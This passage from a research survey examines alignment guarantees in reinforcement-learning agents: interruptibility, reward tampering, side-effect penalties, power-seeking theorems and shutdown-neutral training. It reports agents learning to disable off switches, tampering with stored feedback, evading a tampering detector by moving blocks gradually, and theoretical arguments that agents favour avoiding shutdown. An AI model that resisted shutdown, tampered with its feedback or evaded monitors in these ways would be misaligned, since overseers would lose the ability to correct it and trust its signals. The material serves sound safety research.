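If Elliott and colleagues had stopped training at step 2,000 in the run they illustrate, the mouse would have learned to seek the corner. They suggest that goal misgeneralization is arguably the same phenomenon, in which the learner stays with a simple policy because it hasn't yet seen enough to justify a more complex one.

This adds a timescale to the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In the open room, a perfect corner-seeker's regret is proportional to the share of levels with random cheese, and is about 0.62 times that share when the discount is 0.98. If the coefficients stay the same, the switch to cheese-seeking would take about 420,000 episodes at a share of 1% and about 5 million at 0.1%. At a share of zero, the regrets are equal and the simpler policy remains favoured indefinitely. The absolute numbers are no more reliable than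 before, but the pattern is testable. Making levels with random cheese ten times rarer should delay the switch about twelvefold. The experiments don't test this, because these levels never made up less than 40% of the total.

People who explain a learned goal by its simplicity often decide which goal was simple after seeing which one the agent learned. The learning coefficient reduces that risk because it is measured on the network and doesn't depend on how easily a person can describe the goal. It could also account for details that the earlier theorem ignores. For example, estimates of λ could show whether marking the dish in six input channels made dish-following simpler for the network.

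Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to agents that gather resources in every environment, since one general habit may be simpler than many tailored strategies. They do not test this experimentally.

### What an earlier goal leaves behind

While the mouse trained on the same mix of levels throughout, Brown and Young changed the goal partway through training for some of their agents. Their 298 agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape. Some trained on only one goal, for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

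Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which gave 276 test environments with 100 episodes each. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never belonged to a goal.

Training did not require an agent's choices between these objects to be consistent, but they largely were. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, and assumed that a larger difference in scores makes the agent more likely to choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

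Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds. Early goals could also block later ones. After training on red diamonds, an agent retrained on red crosses came to value red more but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Because it already valued red objects, it had less to learn from the shape. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order often changed the agent's final preferences.

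Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in the 2022 experiment with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

### A small model of changing preferences

Brown and Young's model, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w. A list φ marks an object's colour and shape, and a matrix S describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The object's value is

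v = φ · Sw.

If an object with value v is the only one in the maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). With two objects of values a and b, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are proportional to eᵃ, eᵇ and 1.

The model then simulates training by adjusting w to increase

J = p + τh(p),

where h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half, and τ sets how strongly the model resists certainty. Without a distractor, the gradient is

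(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Training therefore stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If w starts a stage at w₀, it ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ.

The expression in brackets is the goal's remaining shortfall in value divided by a measure of how easily the network learns its features. A second goal that already has a high value therefore causes little change. With the fitted S and τ, and initial values of zero for simplicity, the equation gives the following values:

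| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the diamond keeps almost all of its value, and the cross gains only about a third of the value it would have had without the earlier training. A red cross is worth 1.43 in both the first and last rows, so performance on the final task would not reveal the difference.

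Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to all the agents. To test the model on unfamiliar kinds of training, they also fitted it to one kind of agent and used it to predict the choices of another. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Full model | Order ignored | Last stage only | Equal chances |
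|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | The same agents | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| One-stage agents | Two-stage agents | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Agents without distractors | Agents with distractors | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The second row is the most impressive because the model had not been fitted to any agent with two stages of training, yet its error was about half that of equal guessing. In the first row, knowing the earlier goal helps a lot, but knowing which goal came first adds little on average, so the role of order should not be overstated. When fitted to all the agents and tested on the same agents, the model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the comparison left out the chance of reaching neither.

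Each agent had only one training seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training could rely on different colour channels depending on the seed, so some of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no model of the training history could predict. All the agents used the same type of network, so the strong effect of shape may be specific to that type.

### A fitted model and a derived prediction

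Brown and Young fitted their parameters to about 82,000 observed sets of choices. The resulting model can predict what a similar agent will prefer after a new sequence of goals, which makes it the more useful of the two for forecasting. But the values in S come from the data, and fitting them for a different architecture would probably require a new population of agents.

Elliott and colleagues derived the direction of the change in λ from a theory, so they had no parameters to adjust if λ had moved the other way. That makes the match better evidence about how training works, although the prediction is much less specific. The theory doesn't predict which policies the mouse will pass through, and the researchers found those by watching it. They also estimated λ only at weights that training had already reached.

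In a room this small, a researcher could get around that last limit by training networks to imitate each candidate policy and estimating λ for each one. The researcher could then use the formula to predict the order of the phases, including any that would be skipped, before the first reinforcement learning run.

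## Guarantees about interruption and tampering, checked in networks

Some alignment theorems show that a learning algorithm has a certain property, whatever goal the agent ends up with. For example, the algorithm may learn nothing from an operator's interruptions, or may give the agent no reason to tamper with its own feedback. Most of these proofs assume the agent stores its value estimates in a table, so researchers have run the same algorithms with neural networks to see whether the property still holds.

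### What an interruption teaches

Suppose a warehouse robot earns more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The reward function is correct, but the robot may learn to stay indoors because so many trips outside earn nothing. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch because being shut down loses it reward.

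Orseau and Armstrong (2016) use this example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* to introduce safe interruptibility. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, its on-policy relative, does not. Q-learning's target uses the highest value estimate in the next state, whereas Sarsa's uses the estimate for the action the agent takes there.

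Their counterexample has two states and a discount of 0.5. In the first state, action B earns 0.9 and leads back to the same state, while action A earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, A earns 1 again, but the operator may force the agent to take B, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing A is worth 2 and always choosing B is worth 1.8.

Give both learners the correct estimates for a world without interruptions. In the first state these are 2 for A and 1.9 for B, and in the second they are 2 for A and 1 for B. The agent now takes A in the first state, and the operator forces B in the second. With a step size of 0.5, the two rules update the first state's estimate for A as follows:

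| Rule | Next estimate used | Target | New estimate for A | Estimate for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 (best action) | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 | 1.9 | A |
| Sarsa | 1 (forced action) | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | B |

A single interruption has changed Sarsa's preference, though Sarsa isn't wrong about reward. If the operator interrupts at least half of the visits to the second state, going there is worth at most 1.75, and staying away is worth 1.8. An agent that stays away never gets interrupted, which is what the operator wanted to avoid. The remedy is to change one term in Sarsa's update so that it uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator forced.

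The proof for Q-learning requires the usual tabular conditions, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If interruptions always worked, the operator could prevent this, so the agent must sometimes ignore the button. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring it after t steps is 1 / log t, which is still 10% after 22,000 steps and 5% after 485 million.

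### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test how agents respond to interruption. The shortest path to the goal crosses a tile that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends. Because the agent loses a point every step, an interrupted episode returns −100. A detour leads to a button that disables the interruption. Pressing it raises the average return, but the designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

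Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, with the small networks described earlier. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, is off-policy, while A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, is on-policy. As they had expected, Rainbow ignored the interruptions and A2C learned to press the button. Only the Rainbow result bears on a proof, because Orseau and Armstrong proved nothing about policy-gradient methods. Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of the runs, which weakens the evidence somewhat because the guarantee is supposed to hold in every run.

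The match required a change to the code. When the environment interrupts an agent that chose "left" on the interruption tile, it replaces that action with "up", and Rainbow has to record "up". If Rainbow records "left", it learns that going left from that tile often fails to move it, and it treats the interruption as an ordinary feature of the warehouse. The theorem assumes that the learner knows which action was executed, but an ordinary training loop may store the action that the network proposed.

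Leike and colleagues also turned off one of Rainbow's standard improvements, which adds up the rewards of several steps before bootstrapping. Those rewards depend on the actions the agent executed, so the improvement makes learning partly on-policy. But van Hasselt and colleagues found that bootstrapping after a single step makes runaway value estimates more likely, a drawback the theorem doesn't cover.

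### When ignoring the override does harm

In a second gridworld, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a piece of gold. The whisky earns 5 points and the gold earns 50. After drinking, the agent moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold, so the best policy is to walk around the flask.

Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the state after the drink as if the agent could walk straight to the gold from there, so the 5 points seem to have no downside. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the whisky. The Q-learning version also learned to avoid it when it added up rewards over three steps, so a routine setting can remove the off-policy property.

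Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that agents' behaviour in the off-switch and whisky gridworlds depends on which action the update uses. Leike and colleagues had attributed this behaviour to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but that distinction doesn't predict it. Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. They trained each 15 times for 100 million steps on the off-switch gridworld and on a smaller whisky gridworld.

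| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action sampled from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action as executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but they behave in opposite ways. The first was less stable in the off-switch gridworld, where single runs switched between strategies late in training. Langlois and Everitt think their fixed learning rate was probably the cause. No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both gridworlds, because each one either takes changes to its actions into account or doesn't. A designer can get both right by deciding case by case which action to record. If the learner records the action it intended before the whisky interfered, even Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and avoids the flask.

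Langlois and Everitt's third environment shows why one might want an agent that ignores oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and each has a flaw in its reward that the agent can exploit. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborts the task if the policy would exploit the flaw there. In all 100 runs, Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor aborted the task. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, also in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable, although it earns less reward, because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

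### Several learners at once

The guarantee for Q-learning also assumes that the agent is the only learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions to follow too closely, even though Bob has never interrupted it.

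With several learners, the best policy for one depends on the others, so "the policy that would be best without interruptions" is no longer well defined. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that, given the current estimates, state and action, the next update doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learners that see everyone's actions meet this condition, but independent Q-learners, which see only their own, do not.

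The proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, explores at random 20% of the time, and always plays 1 when interrupted. If the first agent plays 0, it earns the point only when the second explores and picks 0. The chance of that is 10% without interruptions and 1% if interruptions take effect 90% of the time. The first agent's estimate of the reward for playing 0 therefore depends on interruptions it can't observe.

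Telling every agent when an interruption has happened, and deleting those steps from the training data, restores the property. Deleting data can introduce bias in general, but it doesn't here because an interruption changes only which actions the agents take, not the effects of those actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, and warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

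### Separating the question from the action

An interruption changes the agent's actions but leaves its rewards correct. In the tampering problem, the agent chooses its own actions but can corrupt the feedback it learns from. For instance, a personal assistant that learns from satisfaction ratings could steer its user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-part solution. First, a supervisor scores each action for its long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes approval one step at a time, with a discount factor of 0. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at every step. It executes one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and updates only on that score.

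One of their examples has an intended action with an approval of 1 and a tampering action with an approval of 0. Executing the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent then receives. The average feedback is as follows:

| Action the agent asks about | True approval | Same action executed | Separate action executed, tampering half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
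| Tampering | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

When the agent requests a score for the action it executes, tampering appears better by 9 points. When the scored action is separate from the executed one, tampering inflates the scores of both options equally, and the intended action stays ahead by 1 point.

The theorem assumes that corruption always works this way, adding an amount that depends on the state the agent reaches and not on the question it asked. Write δ(s, k) for the true approval of action k in state s, c for the corruption, and π for the policy. The expected policy-gradient update is then

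E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second term can be split into two factors because the executed action, which determines c, is independent of k. Its last factor is always 0 because the action probabilities must add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as without corruption. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for a tabular version of Q-learning, but only if each update is divided by the probability that the agent asked about that action. Without this correction, the algorithm can learn to tamper even though the average feedback favours the intended action at every step. The policy changes during training, and when the agent leans towards tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so inflated scores accumulate on the tampering action. They ran each variant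 100 times on the two-action example. The intended action had the higher estimate more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none when the agent asked about the action it executed. This failure can occur without a neural network, and someone who understood only the idea of separating the action asked about from the action executed could easily miss it.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

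In an ordinary simulator, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the game can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a 3D platform without such a channel. It stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can pick up, push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, while moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

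In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point and then opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the stored number is ever off by more than 10. Uesato and colleagues trained most agents for about 100 million steps, with two seeds each. The approval came from a network they had trained on a version of the task with secure rewards.

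| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
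| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The other rows should be compared with the first, in which an agent with secure rewards disturbs the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it gains nothing from them. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

By that standard, the policy-gradient version did as well as the theory could guarantee, while the Q-learning version tampered twice as often as the baseline. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the network may make the correction less effective, though they don't rule out other causes. That would be a real difference between tabular and network results, but two seeds aren't enough to be sure of its size.

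Most of the improvement over standard training came before decoupling was added. Agents that maximized approval one step at a time didn't seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them while collecting apples. They also had a much more informative signal than the standard agent, because their approval came from a network that had already solved the task. In a second task, where the approver penalized tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference.

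The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment. Uesato and colleagues say their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings and may fail in their own REALab tasks. For example, an action could raise the feedback only for questions about that same action. The low tampering rates suggest that the method tolerates some violation of the assumption, but the proof doesn't explain why. The approver in the experiment was a program that could answer about 100 million questions. A person would be far slower and would have to judge actions that the agent never took.

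The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on a separate standard agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector's results on the first agent were therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an agent that gained by evading it.

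Storing feedback in the blocks reduced one imitation agent's return to about half its usual level and the other's to about a quarter. These agents received a demonstrator's action as a code number, which a random bump could shift for the rest of the episode. A constant shift doesn't change which of two approval scores is higher, but it turns one action's code into another's.

### Short-sightedness without decoupling

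*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on the short-sighted part alone. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control any later state or reward, although it can still gain by misleading the supervisor about its current action. In one test, a gridworld agent earns reward for moving a block and can obstruct the camera to score twice. The gridworld experiments used both a table and a small network, and separate experiments used language models. Ordinary training taught agents to exploit the reward over several steps, but this method did not.

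The method requires that approval never depend on the action's actual outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues let outcomes influence approval, agents could again learn to exploit the reward over several steps, even though they were maximizing only the next score. The method also can't prevent tampering that pays off in a single step, such as throwing a REALab block within reach. Decoupling addresses that case, provided the corruption doesn't depend on the question.

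## Side-effect penalties and shutdown training, from tables to networks

A designer can also change the reward, either to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid or to remove an agent's incentive to run for longer. Researchers tried both ideas first with tables and later with networks. Related theorems concern why agents might seek power and avoid shutdown, but people still disagree about whether these theorems apply to trained agents.

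### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

A robot that assembles widgets shouldn't break the conveyor belt along the way, but no designer can list everything it should leave alone. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids the need for a list. Broken equipment is bad because it makes many later goals harder to reach, so AUP penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the reward as

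R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and acted optimally for that reward afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

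Suppose λ is 0.1 and there is one auxiliary reward. The agent could earn a return of 10 under that reward after doing nothing, but only 2 after smashing a vase that blocks its path. The penalty for smashing the vase is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points. An action that raised the attainable return from 10 to 18 would receive the same penalty, because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. AUP therefore discourages an agent from gaining abilities as well as from losing them.

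The penalty is small for actions that are easy to undo, such as pushing a crate that the agent can push back, but it may be larger for wedging the crate in a corner. Turner and colleagues prove that if auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the best returns from the two states differ by at most (1 − gᵏ)/(1 − g), where g is the discount. With their discount of 0.97, the limit is 1 for states one step apart and about 8.8 for states ten steps apart. An irreversible change can make a difference of up to 33.

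The proof doesn't show that preserving random goals also preserves what the designers care about. Experiments first supported that hypothesis in gridworlds with a few dozen states. An earlier team that included Turner and Tadepalli drew auxiliary rewards at random in these gridworlds and learned the attainable returns with tabular Q-learning. In one of the gridworlds, good results required about five auxiliary rewards.

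### From dozens of states to billions

SafeLife has billions of states and is based on the Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. The agent walks through a world of these cells and can create or destroy cells next to it. In the "append" tasks it earns reward for building gray cells on blue tiles, and in the "prune" task it earns reward for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of the episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 points.

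In a world this large, an agent would need far too much experience to learn returns for rewards drawn at random over the raw observations. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and used the images to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. It compressed each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. They trained another network for a million steps to learn the attainable returns for that reward. They then trained the agent with PPO for 3.9 million steps while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

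The table compares AUP with plain PPO, which had no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells (append-still-easy) | Higher | 28% |
| Build among more green cells (append-still) | Lower | 63% |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random (append-spawn) | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About the same | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects least in the removal task, where it prevented only a quarter of them. A much cruder penalty, for every cell that differs from its starting state, prevented far more, although its agent earned less reward. The crude penalty suits worlds where little changes unless the agent acts, but when yellow cells appeared at random, its agent wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP did worst on reward in append-still, where its episodes averaged about 780 steps, against 472 for PPO.

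Surprisingly, one auxiliary reward was enough, although nobody had chosen it for any connection to green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable return for most goals, so almost any goal can serve as a proxy for the others. But using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked poorly, whereas adding more had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. They have no firm explanation, but one possible cause is that the formula assumes exact returns, which a network can only estimate. Auxiliary rewards based on a richer encoding were harder to learn and mostly led to more side effects.

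A theory of optimal agents also can't explain AUP's higher reward in two tasks, because a penalty can't increase the task reward of an agent that already maximizes it. The penalty must have helped the network learn, perhaps by guiding it towards useful behaviour early on.

These results need some discounting because the agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. In a separate batch of runs on the easiest task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects, so the 28% in the table is probably too favorable. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels, though even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO. When the penalty's strength, λ, rose well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving altogether.

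### Why most goals might favour staying on

The idea that attainable returns rise and fall together across goals also appears in the theory of power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper published in its final form in 2021, define the power of a state as an average over possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

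V(s) is the best return the agent can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s at the start, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

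Their main theorem concerns agents that maximize long-run average reward. If one set of possible long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes, then for most reward functions it is at least as good to end up in the larger set. Here "most" means that, across all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards to different states, the larger set is better at least as often as the smaller one.

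For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one end state, or stay on and reach any of three others. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of draws. Counting reassignments gives the same fraction, since four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways and shutdown gets the highest in 6 of them. With 99 other end states, staying on would be optimal in 99% of draws.

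Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

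### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem counts reward functions, but designers don't pick a reward function at random and then compute the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in large environments. Turner later objected to drawing conclusions about trained agents from optimal policies.

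Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the argument. They assume that a trained agent acts as if it were maximizing some reward function that produces optimal behaviour in every state it visited in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. They then consider an agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. It could keep returning to n of those unfamiliar states.

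If a learned reward function makes shutdown the best choice, it must give shutdown a higher reward than each of those n states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of them makes moving on the better choice, provided the discount is close enough to 1. The swapped version fits the training experience equally well, because the agent never visited either state. Every reward function that makes shutdown the best choice therefore has n counterparts that make avoiding it better. If all of them are equally likely, the agent is at least n times as likely to avoid shutdown as to choose it. With n = 3, the probability of avoiding shutdown is again at least 3 in 4.

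The weak point is the assumption that every possible reward for new states is equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this allows nothing learned in training to carry over to those states. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes doesn't need separate lessons about albino ones, and networks also apply what they learn to similar cases. The CoinRun experiments support this objection. When Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the last fifth of the level, the agents also went for coins in the first four-fifths. That would have been very unlikely if training had left every possible reward for those positions equally probable.

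This undermines the premise, but the conclusion could still be true. A network's inductive bias might favour staying on more strongly than a simple count would, for instance if gathering resources is an especially simple behaviour to learn, as Elliott and colleagues suggest. If so, the case for expecting power-seeking would depend on evidence about that bias.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also challenges the counting argument by imagining that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With nine such states in the earlier example, entering would be optimal in 9 of 12 draws.

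Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would treat being anywhere in Dreamland as much the same as being off. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the number of states depends partly on how the modeller chose to describe the world.

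Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that the behaviour of agents with rearranged values is little evidence of what it will do. Even if agents do avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity to do so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important kernel of truth in the power-seeking claim. But it notes that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, and in those cases the claim doesn't predict what the agent will do.

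### What a testbed would have to measure

The disputed claim is about how agents respond to shutdown in unfamiliar situations where the training reward doesn't determine what they do. Showing that an agent avoids shutdown when this earns reward would therefore not settle the dispute. For example, the A2C agent of Leike and colleagues learned to disable its off switch because doing so raised its return in training.

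A direct test would be to train a large population of agents on different goals, then offer each one a choice between a final exit and a region with one or more places to settle. If counting end states predicts their choices well, the share of agents that avoid the exit should rise from about 1/2 to 3/4 to 9/10 as the number of places goes from one to three to nine. A second version would replace the exit with a closed group of harmless rooms. If agents entered the rooms much more often than they had taken the exit, that would match the theorem's prediction for Dreamland.

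Appearance and position would need to vary independently of whether a state is final, or a habit such as going right could look like a preference for staying on. Randomly moving agents would be another baseline, since they may enter a large region more often than a small one. Brown and Young's 298 maze agents show that a population of useful size is practical.

The hardest part would be teaching the agent that the exit is final without teaching it how much the exit is worth. An agent that leaves early during training loses the rest of its reward, so ordinary reinforcement trains it to avoid the exit. If it never uses the exit in training, it may not learn that the exit is final.

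### Rewarding a varied choice of episode length

Designers can try to train away whatever preferences agents have by default. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want agents to care about what they achieve in an episode of a given length but to have no preference between lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

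Their gridworlds contain coins and a button that delays the end of the episode. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and the reward for a coin depends on its earlier choices in that series. This is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST:

reward = b^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of the length it chose. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length in the series, i is the current episode's number in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. b is a constant between 0 and 1.

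Suppose b is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can, so that c/m is 1. If it keeps choosing the long episode, its rewards change as follows:

| Episode | Earlier choices | Reward for long | Reward for short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 long | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2 long | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 3 long | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Over a series of 64 episodes, always choosing the longer episode earns 18.8 in total, while choosing by a fair coin toss each time earns 66.9 on average. The agent can't tell which episode of the series it is in, so it has to vary its choice at random rather than on a schedule. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected return chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

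They measure usefulness and neutrality separately. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each with equal probability.

DReST needs a learner that can converge to a stochastic policy, so the team used a tabular version of REINFORCE. After about 131,000 episodes, ten DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 and 0.936.

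Dividing by m requires knowing how much the agent could have collected, which is hard in a realistic task. Thornley and colleagues therefore dropped the division in one experiment and made one length worth up to ten times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the agent chose the less common length at least 11% of the time, so a rough estimate of m may be good enough.

### DReST in networks and language models

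Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, replaced the table with a network that has three hidden layers of 512 units. They trained it with PPO or A2C for 100 million steps on 976 small gridworlds, then tested it on gridworlds that were not in the training set. They also fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice questions about whether to press the button and which coin to take. A later version of the paper uses two larger models and everyday tasks, such as writing a policy memo with or without extra time.

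| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Network, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Network, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

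The table-based agents were tested in the gridworld they trained in, and all the others were tested on new cases. For the two larger language models, "without DReST" means before any fine-tuning.

Neutrality was lower in the small networks than in the table. An agent that scored 0.75 in every gridworld would choose one of the two lengths nearly four times out of five. Some of the shortfall comes from generalization, since the same networks scored about 0.84 on their training gridworlds. Training on more varied gridworlds helped a lot. After 20 million steps of PPO, agents trained on only 34 gridworlds scored 0.52 for neutrality on new ones, while agents that also trained on rotated, reflected and shifted copies scored 0.81.

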